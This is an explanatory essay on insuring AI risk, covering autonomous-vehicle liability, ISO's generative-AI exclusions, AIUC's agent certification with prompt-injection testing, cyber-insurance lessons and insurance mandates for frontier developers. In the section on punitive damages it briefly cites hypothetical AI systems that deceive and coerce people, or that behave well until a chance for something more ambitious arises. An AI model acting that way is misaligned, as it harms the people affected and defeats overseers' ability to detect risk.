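Lawyers who represent crash victims also earn money from accidents. Their lobby, the American Association for Justice, has been a prominent opponent of federal legislation on autonomous vehicles for nearly a decade, according to Marginal Revolution. The lawyers particularly want to keep the right to sue manufacturers over defective products. Democrats worried about jobs have joined the opposition and want heavy trucks excluded from the legislation.

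Trial lawyers have a worse incentive than insurers, who at least keep the savings until premiums adjust. A lawyer paid a share of each settlement loses income as soon as crashes fall. Avraham and Porat's argument therefore fits trial lawyers better than it fits insurers. But the right to sue also gives manufacturers a reason to build safe cars, so here too the same demand could come from self-interest or from concern for victims. APCIA, whose members often face these lawyers in court, also opposed blanket immunity for manufacturers.

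The blog Marginal Revolution argues that lawsuits do little to make self-driving cars safer and that insurers could do better. It recommends following Britain's Automated and Electric Vehicles Act 2018, under which one insurer covers the car whether a person or the software is driving. The insurer pays the victim, then recovers the money from the manufacturer if the software was at fault. The blog predicts that insurers will price each system accurately, because fleets produce so much data, and will therefore act as continuous safety regulators.

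### When insurance weakens the carmaker's incentive

That plan works only if the cost of a crash falls on the company that can prevent it. *Safety, Liability, and Insurance Markets in the Age of Automated Driving* (Vignon and Bahrami, 2024) uses a mathematical model to show how ordinary ("legacy") car insurers could hinder the plan without opposing anything.

In the model, every car drives itself and technology causes every crash. A carmaker chooses how safe to make the car, and another company may install equipment on part of the road to help the car. Owners can buy crash insurance from the carmaker, the road-equipment company or a traditional insurer. If one company ran all three businesses, it would cover every loss and take the full cost of crashes into account when choosing safety levels, though it would charge more than is socially best.

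When the companies act separately, owners still end up with full cover, but the carmaker considers only the part of each loss that it pays. Suppose a crash costs $100,000, and a safety improvement costing $60 per car per year cuts the yearly chance of a crash by 0.1 percentage points, which prevents $100 of expected losses a year. A carmaker that covers the whole loss will make the improvement. If a legacy insurer covers half, the carmaker saves only $50 and won't make it.

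Vignon and Bahrami show that a liability rule can restore the incentive. The carmaker would pay a share of each loss, and that share would shrink as its technology got safer. The share would be set so that the best level of safety is also the most profitable one. The rule can work even if legacy insurers cover the rest. It would be costly to run because someone would have to judge the quality of the technology after a crash, though safety standards set in advance would make this easier.

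They also find that when the cost of a crash is uncertain and carmakers cap what they will pay, owners may benefit from buying extra cover from legacy insurers. In some of their numerical examples, however, legacy insurers do harm even then.

The harmful result depends on the model's assumption that the carmaker treats the insurer's premium as fixed when it decides how safe to make the car. If insurers cut premiums by $50 for cars with the improvement, buyers would pay up to $50 more for them, and the carmaker would again gain $100 from spending $60. It would have a similar effect if insurers recovered their share from the carmaker, as British law allows when the software is at fault. Legacy insurers therefore do the most damage when they charge the same price for safe and unsafe systems and recover nothing from manufacturers. To avoid that, they need to know how many times each system has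 crashed and over how many miles, and most companies do not have to tell them the mileage.

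## AI cover today: pricing safety, excluding the risk, or waiting

Car insurers know what a crash costs, and driverless cars threaten premiums that they already collect. But insurers have little record of losses from chatbots and AI agents (programs that act for a user, for example by placing orders or moving money), and they earn almost no revenue from covering them. The interest in preserving risk that worries Avraham and Porat should therefore matter little for now. In 2026, some insurers were pricing the risk, some were excluding it, and others were leaving their policies unchanged and waiting for claims.

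### Silent cover

Most insurers began by waiting. American businesses usually buy commercial general liability insurance, which pays when they injure someone, damage property or defame a rival. Until 2026 the standard policy did not mention AI. If a shop's chatbot gave a customer dangerous advice, the insurer might well have had to pay, though its price had never allowed for such a claim. Lawyers call this "silent AI" (Lyons 2026, *Arising Out of AI?*).

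Silent cover weakens the incentive to be careful. A firm that tests its chatbot for months pays the same premium as one that does no testing, much as Michigan's state fund charged about $100 for a fuel tank whether it was new or rusting. Silent cover also exposes insurers to many claims at once. In Lyons's example, a badly calibrated camera system on a production line passes an entire defective batch, leading to thousands of identical claims instead of one. Kevin Kalinich of the insurance broker Aon told Leader's Edge (2025) that real AI cases had already affected eight insurance policies.

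Insurers faced a similar problem about 20 years ago, when they found that ordinary policies were covering losses from hacking. They excluded those losses and sold separate cyber policies, which bring in more than $14 billion a year worldwide, according to the Foundation for Defense of Democracies, a Washington think tank (FDD, 2025).

### What the new exclusions remove

The standard AI exclusions come from the Insurance Services Office (ISO), the bureau that recommended airbag discounts in 1986 and now belongs to the data company Verisk. Insurers had asked for a way to limit their exposure, according to *Verisk to Roll Out New General Liability Exclusions for Generative AI Exposures*, an article from the insurance agents' trade association Big “I”. The three forms took effect in January 2026, and each insurer can choose whether to use them. Insurance Journal's *Insurer Interest in AI Exclusions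 Growing as Risk Becomes Omnipresent* (2026) describes them, along with a much broader exclusion that the insurer W.R. Berkley wrote for itself in 2025.

| Exclusion | Cover it changes | What it removes |
|---|---|---|
| ISO's CG 40 47 | General liability | Bodily injury, property damage, and personal and advertising injury arising out of generative AI |
| ISO's CG 40 48 | General liability | Only personal and advertising injury arising out of generative AI |
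| ISO's CG 35 08 | Products and completed work | Bodily injury and property damage arising out of generative AI |
| Berkley's PC 51380 | Directors' and officers', professional errors, and fiduciary liability | Any claim arising from the use, development or deployment of AI by anyone |

Suppose a restaurant chain publishes an AI-written advert that defames a competitor, and a court awards the competitor $400,000. The ordinary policy would pay, because defamation counts as personal and advertising injury. With CG 40 47 attached, the chain pays the whole sum itself. It would also have to pay if its chatbot wrongly told a customer with a nut allergy that a dish was safe and the customer had a reaction.

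The wording could reach much further. ISO defines generative AI as a machine-learning system, trained on data, that can create content or responses. An insurer could argue that a camera system that marks parts as sound or faulty produces "responses", even though it creates no text or images. It is also unclear how large a part AI must play in an injury for the injury to arise "out of" it. For example, the exclusion might or might not apply if an engineer asked a chatbot to check one calculation for a ladder that later broke. Alana McMullin, a lawyer who handles insurance disputes, told Insurance Journal that no leading case yet shows how courts will read these clauses.

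She also said that lawsuits give insurers a reason to use them. A study by the broker Gallagher, cited by Insurance Journal, found that AI-related lawsuits rose by 978% between 2021 and 2025 and more than doubled in 2025 alone. Patent and copyright claims made up just under a quarter of the cases.

### How many insurers have adopted them

Nobody seems to have a reliable count of how many insurers are adopting the ISO forms. Joe Lam of Verisk, who helped write them, told Insurance Journal in July 2026 that he did not know. The best data cover insurers' requests to state regulators. Big “I”'s *Discover the Endorsement and Exclusions Filing Trends for 2026* reports that Insuraviews, a company that tracks these filings, analyzed more than 40,000 forms from the first 16 weeks of the year. Seven insurers submitted over 60% of the generative AI exclusions, with almost 28% coming from Liberty Mutual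 and AXA alone. About 40% of the exclusions were for umbrella and excess policies, which pay only after a first policy has run out, so insurers seem to have protected themselves against the largest claims first.

Regulators have rarely refused. They approved more than 80% of requests from Berkshire Hathaway, Chubb and Travelers, according to reporting by The Information cited in PYMNTS's *Big Insurance Backs Away From AI Risk and Startups Rush In*. Insuraviews gives an approval rate of just over 41% and a rejection rate of under 1%, presumably because regulators had not yet ruled on most of the rest. They approved about 98% of the filings they had decided. Those that refused objected to vague definitions, overly broad wording and conflicts with state AI laws.

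An approved form may never appear in a policy. The Big "I" article calls such a form a "back-pocket tool" that an insurer can keep for its riskiest customers. Rosanes (2026) reports in *Think-tank warns brokers against assuming AI is covered* that most insurers' policies were still silent on AI in September 2026, and describes a divided market without a clear standard. Professional liability insurers have gone further, moving between January 2025 and January 2026 from silence to either explicit cover or an absolute exclusion, according to the broker Willis (Insurance Business' *Insurers face hidden AI liability as agent risks multiply*).

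Even an exact count of exclusions would miss some of the ways insurers are reducing AI cover. Fenwick's *The End of ‘Silent AI’?*, a law firm's guide for policyholders, warns that insurers are also narrowing cover through revised definitions and application questions, changes that a customer may notice only after making a claim. Cyber policies have changed least, and some now state that they cover fraud using deepfakes. The broadest exclusions are in policies that protect managers and employers.

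Insuraviews' presenters called the filings a "coordinated market adjustment". Avraham and Porat would recognise the pattern from *Hartford Fire*, which also concerned insurers acting together to narrow what they covered. But American insurers routinely use shared forms, which ISO releases to everyone on the same day, so similar timing doesn't show a conspiracy. Insurers that turn away new premiums are also doing little to increase demand, unless they plan to sell the missing cover separately, as they did with cyber.

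### Exclusion and safety

Gregory Allen of the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, describes insurers as "regulating by withdrawal" in *The Insurance Industry's Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* (2026). He thinks they are pulling back because they cannot verify what their customers do to control AI. He notes that the cyber insurance market took about 20 years to develop, and proposes government measures to speed up the development of AI cover.

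Insurers' retreat from silent cover may hurt the adoption of AI without hurting safety. A company that has to pay for its own chatbot's mistakes has more reason to prevent them than one whose insurer pays and charges nothing extra. Trout measures insurers' effect on safety against a world where nobody had insurance. By that measure, an insurer that excludes AI has no effect, and silent cover could easily have made safety worse.

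The argument is weaker for companies that could not pay for the harm they cause, since losing insurance does little to make them careful and leaves their victims without compensation. PYMNTS reports a law firm's view that small and medium-sized companies are the most exposed. Exclusions can also lead to deaths if they delay an AI system that is safer than the people it would replace.

*Why insurance companies should encourage solid AI risk management*, an article on the OECD's AI site, argues that insurers should demand good risk management from customers instead of excluding AI. It cites the insurers that, before the 2008 financial crisis, guaranteed mortgage securities they did not understand. That example supports exclusions at least as well, because those insurers would have done less damage by refusing to guarantee the securities.

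Exclusions may also make testing profitable for insurers. The Geneva Association, the insurance industry's think tank, reports that companies that use generative AI heavily, or have already had a serious incident, tend to be the most interested in insuring it. This is adverse selection, the same problem health insurers feared from genetic tests. Suppose 20 companies out of 100 will each cost an insurer $50,000 a year in AI claims, and the other 80 will each cost $2,000. If general liability policies cover AI for everyone, the average cost is $11,600. If AI cover is sold separately, and all 20 risky companies buy it along with ten of the others, the average is $34,000. The ten safe buyers will soon leave unless the insurer can identify them and charge them less. An insurer that sells separate AI cover therefore has a much stronger reason to examine its customers than a general insurer has.

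### How one AI agent got its insurance

Sellers of separate AI cover include the large reinsurer Munich Re and start-ups such as Armilla, Corgi, Embroker and Mayflower Specialty. According to PYMNTS, their coverage limits range from $2 million to $50 million, and premiums range from a few hundred dollars to several hundred thousand dollars a year. Such policies are useful to a company whose chatbot misquotes prices, but their limits are tiny compared with the losses from the catastrophes that worry Trout.

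The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), Trout's employer, has the best-documented process. When it launched in July 2025, its chief executive, Rune Kvist, told Fortune (2025) that government regulation was hard to get right and that AI companies were already retreating from their voluntary promises. He presented insurance as a third option. AIUC wrote a standard, AIUC-1, which he compared to SOC 2, a security audit that software companies show to prospective customers.

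ElevenLabs, which makes AI agents that talk to callers, went through this process to insure them. The main steps are:

1. The company chooses which agents to submit, usually beginning with those that could do the most damage. AIUC compares its policies, documents and safeguards with the standard, and helps it fix whatever falls short. The Cloud Security Alliance, an industry group, says the audit typically takes four to eight weeks.
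2. To meet the standard, the company must satisfy 51 requirements in six areas, which are data and privacy, security, safety, reliability, accountability, and society.
3. Testers run thousands of simulated conversations and attacks, modelled on real AI failures. Some try prompt injection, which means hiding instructions in text that the agent reads. ElevenLabs' agents went through 5,835 tests in 14 categories of risk.
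4. The company receives a certificate and can buy insurance. AIUC repeats the tests at least every quarter and the certification every year.

The policy covers losses from invented answers, leaked data, copyright claims, defamatory statements and mistaken actions, according to a profile of AIUC in the newsletter Why You Should Join. Suppose an insured AI agent wrongly tells 2,000 callers that their tickets are refundable, and the company refunds each of them $150. A policy with a $25,000 deductible would pay $275,000 of the $300,000 loss.

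### Whether a safer agent costs less to insure

AIUC uses its test results in place of the claims history that insurers lack, according to *Underwriting Superintelligence*, an episode of The Cognitive Revolution podcast with the company. Turning those results into a price still takes some guesswork, because the tests measure how often an agent fails in hard situations but not how often it meets them in use. Suppose an agent fails 0.2% of its tests and handles a million calls a year. If one call in 10,000 is as hard as the tests, the agent will fail about once every five years. At $50,000 a failure, expected claims are $10,000 a year, and with a loading of 30% of the premium, the premium is about $14,300. If one call in 1,000 is that hard, the premium is about $143,000.

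The tests can still help compare agents. If one agent fails half as often as another in tests for the same job, and the tests resemble real calls, its expected claims are half as large, whichever guess about hard calls is right. AIUC could therefore offer safer agents an accurate discount before it knew the correct price for any of them.

The Why You Should Join profile says that safer systems get better terms and that riskier ones must fix their problems before they can buy insurance at all. But the newsletter exists to interest people in working at the companies it describes, so this is weak evidence. The premiums charged for two similar agents with different test results would be much stronger evidence.

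Public evidence that these requirements have changed a product is also hard to find. ElevenLabs says the tests confirmed how robust its agents were, which implies that they passed but not that the company had to improve anything. A company would be more convincing if it named a fault the testers had found and explained how it fixed it. The record of William Merrill's bureau for electrical goods in the 1890s comes close to this kind of evidence, since only about half the products it tested passed. If AIUC published its failure rate, outsiders could judge how demanding the standard is.

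They have some reason to ask, because AIUC earns money when AI companies choose its certificate, and ElevenLabs, which is certified under the standard, also helps write its requirements for voice agents. ElevenLabs' advice may well be expert, and ISO's exclusions also came from people with an interest in the result, but a standard that its customers help write can easily become too lenient. *What to Make of AIUC-1, a New AI Agent Certification* points out that the certificate reflects only the annual audit, while an agent may change many times in a year. Trout himself warns that checks of this kind could turn into box-ticking.

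Harbor, a start-up in San Francisco, plans to continuously monitor every agent a customer runs, block bad decisions before they take effect, and cover the remaining risk with its own money, according to Insurance Business' *AI exclusions are spreading* (2026). The monitoring resembles the device that cut drivers' claims by 23% while it was plugged in. It would also record how often agents meet difficult situations, which is the number missing from the calculation above. Harbor had only just raised $10 million in October 2026, so it has no record to judge yet.

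### What happened in cyber insurance

Daniel Schwarcz, who wrote with Kenneth Abraham against the regulation thesis, doubts that any of this will do much for safety. He and Josephine Wolff, a scholar of cybersecurity policy, argue from the experience of cyber insurers in *The Limits of Regulating AI Safety Through Liability and Insurance* (2025). They say cyber insurers have tried and failed for more than two decades to collect the data they need.

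Companies had to report breaches of personal data but not most other attacks, and they kept quiet about the rest to protect their reputations and avoid lawsuits. Early cyber policies therefore covered little except data breaches. When insurers did build up claims records, attackers changed their methods. In 2019 and 2020 claims for ransomware, in which criminals lock a company's files and demand payment, rose so sharply that insurers doubled or tripled many customers' premiums.

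Insurers also struggled to tell careful customers from careless ones. Security professionals used to join underwriters on customer visits, according to the Stimson Center's *Market Incentives*, but the industry now relies on long questionnaires that miss how well a company has set up its defences. Insurers that demand more could lose customers to rivals that don't. As a result, most premiums depend on a company's revenue or industry. Suppose a company could spend $40,000 a year on better security and cut its expected insured losses by $60,000. If its premium stays the same, the insurer saves $60,000 and the company is $40,000 worse off. Only uninsured losses, such as lost customers, would give the company a reason to spend the money.

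Lawyers have made it harder to learn from cyberattacks. Insurers supply lawyers to oversee investigations, and those lawyers sometimes don't want anyone to record which safeguards were in place, because an opponent could use the record in court. Omitting these details may reduce the insurer's payout on one claim, but it also leaves the insurer without information that could help prevent later attacks. Schwarcz and Wolff conclude that cyber insurers have mostly helped customers limit their liability without making attacks less likely.

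Schwarcz and Wolff expect AI to be harder still. Companies don't have to report most AI failures, and a hacked company may never learn that the attacker used AI to write the malware. Experts agree on little beyond general ideas such as audits and testing. Schwarcz and Wolff make an exception for self-driving cars, whose crashes are public and frequent enough to measure.

AIUC's approach answers one of these objections fairly well. A tester can put an AI agent through thousands of conversations, whereas nobody could test a large company's entire security that way, so insurers of agents need not depend on questionnaires. Testing does not help with the other objections, because it cannot show how often agents fail in use and the lawyers will have the same reasons to keep quiet.

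### Multi-factor authentication

Defenders of cyber insurance reply that insurers helped to spread multi-factor authentication, which requires a password and a second proof of identity, such as a code sent to a phone. Schwarcz and Wolff accept that many insurers demand it, and companies that want cover have a reason to comply. The Geneva Association (2026) also finds that insurers influence their customers' security, though it adds that market conditions may weaken the effect. FDD's 2025 memo credits insurers with helping customers respond after an attack.

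The evidence on the other side is mostly about enforcement. A company whose email requires a second login step may truthfully tick "yes" on the form, even if its administrators can still log in from home with only a password. In a public comment, FDD (2026) says that insurers have not used the claims process to hold customers to the safeguards they promised, for fear of losing business or losing in court. It also finds that few security measures have good evidence behind them. Ben-Shahar and Logue think the power to cancel a policy after a false application keeps customers honest, but it won't deter false answers if insurers seldom use it.

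The Geneva Association estimates that only around 10% of small and medium-sized businesses have cyber insurance, and that many attacks still succeed because of weak passwords, unpatched software and other basic failings.

Even if insured companies use multi-factor authentication more than others do, this would not prove that their insurers caused it, because companies that already had it would find insurance easier to buy. The Michigan fuel tank study avoided this problem because the state changed the rules for every owner at once. A similar study could compare break-ins at companies whose insurers began to require multi-factor authentication with those at companies whose insurers did not. Insurers probably sped up the spread of this cheap, well-understood safeguard, but without such a comparison the size of their effect is unknown. AI does not yet have a safeguard that insurers could require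 with the same confidence.

### Compared with car insurers in the 1960s and 1970s

Car insurers also did little at first to make cars themselves safer, so insurers' slow start in AI does not rule out a later push for safety. But most of the conditions that eventually changed car insurers' minds are missing in AI.

| | Car insurers, 1960s and 1970s | AI insurers, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Claims data | Millions of crashes, which HLDI sorted by car model from 1972 | Few claims, spread across many types of policy, and little compulsory reporting |
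| Shared research body | IIHS, founded in 1959, which began crash tests in 1969 | ISO for shared exclusions; start-ups run their own tests |
| Regulator to lobby | A federal agency with power over the design of every new car | State regulators who approve policy wording, and no federal agency that sets safety standards for AI in general |

Claims data on AI will accumulate, but they may be less useful than HLDI's. A car model stays on the road for years, while AI companies replace their models so quickly that a claims record may describe a system nobody uses any more. Testing partly makes up for this, since running an AI agent thousands of times is much cheaper than wrecking a car.

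ISO's exclusions show that insurers can still act together on a new risk, in this case by excluding it. Car insurers couldn't do this, because a car policy that excluded crashes would have been worthless, so rising claims pushed them towards crash tests and federal rules. A general liability insurer can exclude generative AI, keep nearly all its business, and stop caring how often AI fails. That leaves the claims with a few specialists, most of them start-ups competing with one another. Each would have to pay for research that its rivals could copy, and these specialists are much smaller than the insurers that paid for IIHS.

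Without a regulator, these specialists are in the position Liberty Mutual was in during the 1950s, when carmakers were free to ignore its safe car. An insurer that can prove a safeguard works can require its customers to use it, but they may go without insurance instead. One of Allen's four proposals is for the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the federal agency for measurement and technical standards, to keep a database of AI incidents. This would help with the shortage of claims data, and Schwarcz and Wolff also want more compulsory reporting. But NIST cannot make AI companies act on what the database shows, whereas the car safety agency could make carmakers act on the crash tests Haddon brought it.

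## Rules that would change what insurers want from AI developers

As long as insurers can exclude AI from their policies, they have little reason to press developers to be careful. Legislators could give insurers a reason by changing the liability for harm caused by the models of frontier AI developers (the companies that build the most capable general-purpose models), and by requiring these developers to insure against it.

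### Why liability has to come first

A developer that owes nothing to the people it harms has no liability to insure. In comments titled *Draft Report of the Joint California Policy Working Group*, Weil and Arnold (2025) told a group drafting advice on frontier AI that it expected too much from insurance alone, and that a law requiring insurance would not solve the problem. Suppose a model does $50 million of harm a year to strangers, but gaps in the law mean that its developer never pays. An insurer would expect no claims, charge little more than the cost of the paperwork, and offer careful and reckless developers the same price.

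AI developers can already be liable under negligence law, but only if they were careless. Gabriel Weil, a law professor, thinks courts judge carelessness too narrowly. When a driver hits someone with a large car, a court asks whether he was speeding or texting, but not whether the trip was worth the danger. In *Your AI Breaks It?*, Weil expects courts to ask whether a developer ran the usual tests, but not whether it should have released the model at all. He wants them to apply strict liability, which holds people responsible even if they were careful, as courts already do for people who use dynamite or keep tigers.

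Strict liability can also make safety work save an insurer more than legal defense does. Suppose a model has a 1% yearly chance of causing $200 million of harm, and victims who must prove negligence win 30% of the time. The insurer expects to pay $600,000 a year. Lawyers who cut the victims' chances to 10% save it $400,000, while engineers who halve the chance of an accident save it only $300,000. If strict liability means victims always win, the lawyers save nothing and the engineers save $1 million. In practice, lawyers could still argue about whether the model caused the harm.

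Some recent proposals would increase AI developers' liability, and others would reduce it. The model law in the Future of Life Institute's *Holding AI Companies Accountable for Catastrophic Harm* (2026) would make frontier developers strictly liable for disasters that kill at least 100 people, seriously injure 500, significantly disrupt critical infrastructure or destroy $1 billion of property. Developers could not pass the cost to smaller companies by contract.

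By contrast, the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Act* (2026), a bill introduced in February, would protect developers from liability for critical harms they did not cause intentionally or recklessly, as long as they had published a safety protocol and a transparency report. OpenAI supported it, according to PPC Land's *OpenAI backs Illinois bill shielding AI firms from mass casualty liability*. An insurer covering a developer under this law would want to check that the developer had published these documents, but would have much less reason to check whether its safeguards worked.

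California's SB 53, signed in September 2025, mainly requires large developers to report their risks and safeguards. Schwarcz and Wolff approve of this because they think insurers need better data before liability can have much effect. The law limits penalties to $1 million, even for incidents that kill more than 50 people.

SB 53 does not require developers to buy insurance, and neither the Illinois bill's summary nor the model law's main provisions include such a requirement. No American law passed in 2025 or 2026 appears to require frontier developers to buy insurance, though a little-known state bill may propose it.

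### Harm that nobody could pay for

Even strict liability does not solve the judgment-proof problem, because a developer has no financial reason to prevent harm beyond what it can pay for. No plausible insurance policy would cover a $1 trillion disaster, and after a bad enough disaster there might be no working courts to enforce liability.

Weil (2024), in *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance*, proposes charging developers for these risks earlier, when a smaller accident reveals them. In his example, a company runs a clinical trial using an AI system that deceives and coerces people into taking part. The drug injures 100 of them, at a cost of $100,000 each, or $10 million in total. The jury finds that using this system carried a 0.2% chance of a $1 trillion catastrophe, an expected harm of $2 billion, so it awards each victim another $20 million in punitive damages.

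The $2 billion is the right amount only if every equally risky use of AI leads to a similar lawsuit. 500 such uses would then lead, on average, to one catastrophe and $1 trillion in punitive damages. If only one in 50 reached court, there would be ten lawsuits for each catastrophe, and the punitive damages in each would have to be $100 billion, which few companies could pay. Weil accepts that his proposal fails if near misses are this rare. He also describes an AI system that behaves well until it has a chance to do something more ambitious, and such a system would give little warning.

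The law would also have to change, because courts normally award punitive damages only for malice or recklessness and are reluctant to set them at many times the compensation. In this example, they would have to multiply the compensation by 200. Weil thinks state courts or legislatures could relax both limits. He answers the objection that juries cannot estimate the chance of a catastrophe by arguing that any safety policy depends on such an estimate, and that a jury at least knows how the system failed.

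Insurers would care about near misses only if they had to pay the punitive damages. *Insuring Emerging Risks from AI* (Weil, Pistillo and colleagues, 2024), some of whose authors work for the insurer Aioi Nissay Dowa, suggests that insurers might cover these awards. But some states forbid this, and there the developer would pay the whole award and its insurer would have no reason to worry about the catastrophe that the near miss could have become.

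### Two ways to make developers insure

Weil would also require developers to carry more insurance as their models gain dangerous capabilities. To release a model, a developer would have to persuade an insurer that the model was safe enough or raise enough capital to insure itself. Trout objects to letting developers insure themselves. He thinks they are overconfident and racing one another, so he wants an outsider to judge the risk.

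Trout's employer, AIUC, sells AI insurance, though it did not fund his research. He compares two versions of an insurance mandate, and the one he rejects would probably bring AIUC more customers.

| | Broad and shallow | Narrow and deep |
|---|---|---|
| Who must insure | Many developers, and businesses that use their models | The few developers at the frontier |
| Harms covered | Many kinds, including small and frequent ones | Specific catastrophes, such as biological attacks or the failure of critical infrastructure |
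| Minimum cover | About $100 million | $2 billion or more |
| Exclusions | Many allowed | None for the specified catastrophes |
| Who can provide the cover | Any insurer, including a captive | Only insurers with a high rating for financial strength, and no captive with a single owner |

Trout expects the broad mandate to achieve very little. Insurers would compete for the new customers and use claims data to set prices. They would exclude catastrophes wherever the law let them. The largest companies would use captives, insurance subsidiaries that cover only their parent company. If Google's captive paid a $100 million claim, the money would still come from Google, and nobody outside the company would have checked its models.

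Under the narrow mandate, developers would struggle to find insurers willing to sell the cover. Insurers told Trout that a few of them might offer up to a few hundred million dollars, at a yearly premium of about 6% to 10% of the amount covered, compared with typically 0.05% to 0.5% for cyber insurance. He expects the market to fail for cover above $500 million. At the same rates, $2 billion of cover would cost $120 million to $200 million a year, which he thinks the leading developers could afford.

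Even $2 billion of coverage is small compared with the harm that worries Weil. A 0.2% yearly chance of a $1 trillion catastrophe would mean $2 billion a year in expected harm, but only $4 million in expected claims for the insurer. Halving that chance would prevent $1 billion of expected harm a year but save the insurer only $2 million, so the insurer would not pay $50 million a year for a precaution that did this. The developer might, because its premium reflects the insurer's uncertainty as well as expected claims. If the precaution persuaded the insurer to charge 6% of coverage instead of 10%, the developer would save $80 million a year. The mandate's effect on safety therefore depends on whether premiums respond to good evidence of safety.

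To ensure that someone sells the cover, Trout proposes that the government threaten to create a joint underwriting association, a pool through which insurers would have to share the risk. Developers could avoid this by forming a mutual insurer. He prefers the mutual because it would be cheaper, since it would return any surplus to its members, and because it could borrow engineers from the developers, who have most of the relevant expertise. Either way, one insurer would probably cover the whole industry, so it could pay for safety research without rivals copying it.

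A mutual also gives each developer a stake in its rivals' safety. If five developers owned it equally and one of them caused a $2 billion disaster, each would lose $400 million. But each would have to open its systems to an insurer that its competitors partly own, and the developers might agree to be lenient with one another. Trout thinks the rule on financial strength would help the insurer resist pressure to charge too little.

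### What the nuclear industry's insurers show

Trout's precedent is nuclear power. American Nuclear Insurers (ANI), a pool of ordinary insurance companies, covers harm to the public, and the plant owners' mutual, Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited (NEIL), covers other losses. The Price-Anderson Act of 1957 capped total liability for an accident at $560 million. Private insurers could offer only $60 million of cover at the time, so the government promised the other $500 million. Congress later phased out that promise for large reactors and made the industry cover the whole amount. According to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) *Backgrounder on Nuclear Insurance and Disaster Relief*, each site now carries $500 million of insurance from ANI. If an accident costs more, the owners of all 95 participating reactors pay up to about $158 million per reactor, which provides up to about $15 billion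 more.

The precedent for a mutual is weaker than Trout suggests. NEIL insures damage at the plants themselves, for which the NRC requires at least $1.06 billion of cover per site. It has a smaller role in covering harm to the public. In 2019 it reinsured 27% of ANI's risk, according to a draft of the NRC's 2021 report to Congress. The government also did not force insurers to create ANI, though Trout implies it did. The draft describes ANI as a voluntary association and dates the pool to 1956, a year before the Price-Anderson Act.

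The shared payments after a large accident are closer to what Trout wants, because they make every owner pay for the others' accidents. But the $15 billion is spread across 95 reactors, and there are only a handful of frontier developers. Five developers would have to promise $3 billion each to raise the same amount.

American Nuclear Insurers' inspectors look for ways to prevent accidents, according to its *Engineering for Safety*, but its prices do less to encourage safety. The NRC's draft explains that premiums depend mostly on a reactor's size and location, with some adjustment for its operating record. The average premium for a site with one reactor was $987,000 in 2019, so even a 20% discount for a good record would have saved the owner less than $200,000.

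Most of the reward for safety goes to the nuclear industry as a whole. American Nuclear Insurers (ANI) puts about 75% of each premium into a fund to pay claims, and ten years later it refunds part of what is left, based on the whole industry's claims. In 2018 plant owners got back 92% of what ANI had set aside from their 2008 premiums. ANI's member insurers keep the fund's investment income, which makes up about half of what they earn from these risks. Plant owners therefore receive much of the saving from fewer accidents, while insurers earn more if the fund stays large. This should make insurers less likely to fear safer plants, but we can't tell how much ANI has done to make the plants safer, because the Nuclear Regulatory Commission and an industry body also inspect them.

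ANI has been a reliable insurer, and its members have become more willing to keep risk instead of passing it to reinsurers, retaining 66% in 2019, up from 31% in 1998. But ANI's maximum cover has not kept up with inflation. Its 1957 limit of $60 million was worth $546 million in 2019 prices, while its 2019 limit was $450 million. The Fukushima accident in Japan caused more than $200 billion of damage, over 12 times what the American system could raise today. After a disaster of that size, Congress would have to decide whether to pay the rest.

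Weil thinks this arrangement is wrong for AI. Limiting the liability of nuclear plant owners is acceptable because regulators know how to make the plants safe, but nobody knows how to make arbitrarily capable AI systems safe. Allen wants Congress to prepare a federal backstop on the Price-Anderson model for AI losses that private insurers cannot absorb. Trout accepts that a limit on liability would weaken the incentive to be careful, but expects the effect to be small if the limit is high enough, because beyond some point greater liability would not lead to more care.

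In the earlier example, the $50 million precaution cuts the yearly chance of catastrophe by 0.1 percentage points, so it pays for itself only if the companies responsible stand to lose at least $50 billion. A liability limit of $16 billion, like the nuclear industry's, would remove the financial reason to buy it.

Insurers may insist on a limit on liability anyway. ANI contributed much of the NRC draft's section on insurance, which lists the limit on total liability and the restriction on punitive damages among the rules that encourage insurers to offer cover. If legislators wanted both Trout's insurer and Weil's punitive damages, insurers might accept only one of them.

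### Could anyone price the risk?

Schwarcz and Wolff doubt that insurers can price AI catastrophes or know which safeguards to require. They add that many businesses depend on the same few models, so a single failure could cause losses for many of them at once.

Trout replies that an insurer can require particular safeguards without knowing exactly what they are worth. It can also base the premium on the size of the developer's business. If a release would earn $60 million and add $100 million to the premium, the developer has a reason to wait. This pricing would discourage releases but wouldn't reward care, because two developers of the same size would pay the same premium however carefully each had tested its model.

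Trout also argues that insurers price rare disasters reasonably well once they have thought of them. Life insurers plan for pandemics and coped fairly well with COVID-19, while insurers that covered businesses' lost income had not expected long lockdowns and took heavy losses. Before September 11, 2001, ordinary commercial policies usually covered terrorism at no extra charge, and that day's attacks cost insurers $32.5 billion. People are at least already discussing the risk of AI catastrophes.

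Trout's best example is nuclear power. In 1981, researchers calculated from ANI's premiums that insurers expected a serious reactor accident about once in 400 years of operation, while a government study had estimated once in 20,000. By 1992, the accident record showed that the insurers' estimate was closer. However, insurers usually charge extra for risks they do not understand, so the high premiums may have reflected caution more than foresight.

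### Lobbying and low standards

An insurer that has to cover AI companies might lobby to limit those companies' liability. Trout answers that lawyers for victims lobby too, that courts tend to award more when the defendant is insured, and that a study of the liability reforms of the 1970s and 1980s found little sign of insurers' influence. The nuclear industry still gives some reason for concern. A court ruled in 2015 that the Price-Anderson Act did not block some property claims under state law, and ANI told the NRC that such rulings could raise costs for insurers and the industry. But AI developers already lobby for themselves, as OpenAI did in Illinois, so a mutual they owned might add little to that lobbying.

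Private rules could also discourage the government from developing its own expertise. Trout takes this risk seriously but points out that private rules and government regulation can reinforce each other, since the threat of government regulation gives private inspectors a reason to be strict. The nuclear industry has had both for decades. Weil and Arnold also warn that lawmakers could excuse companies from lawsuits if they publish reports and accept outside checks. Developers would then have much less reason to do anything the rules did not specifically require.

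A single insurer might also hold standards down under negligence law, as in the example of the chemical firms and the leak detector. Trout's main answer is again strict liability.

A mutual's members would still have commercial reasons to keep its rules weak, since a three-month safety test delays sales. But a test required of every member would not put any of them behind the others, so they might agree to one that none would adopt alone. Competitors who agree to delay their products could break antitrust law, and Weil suggests exemptions may be needed to slow the race between developers. He also sees a need for international coordination, because developers in other countries could skip the test.
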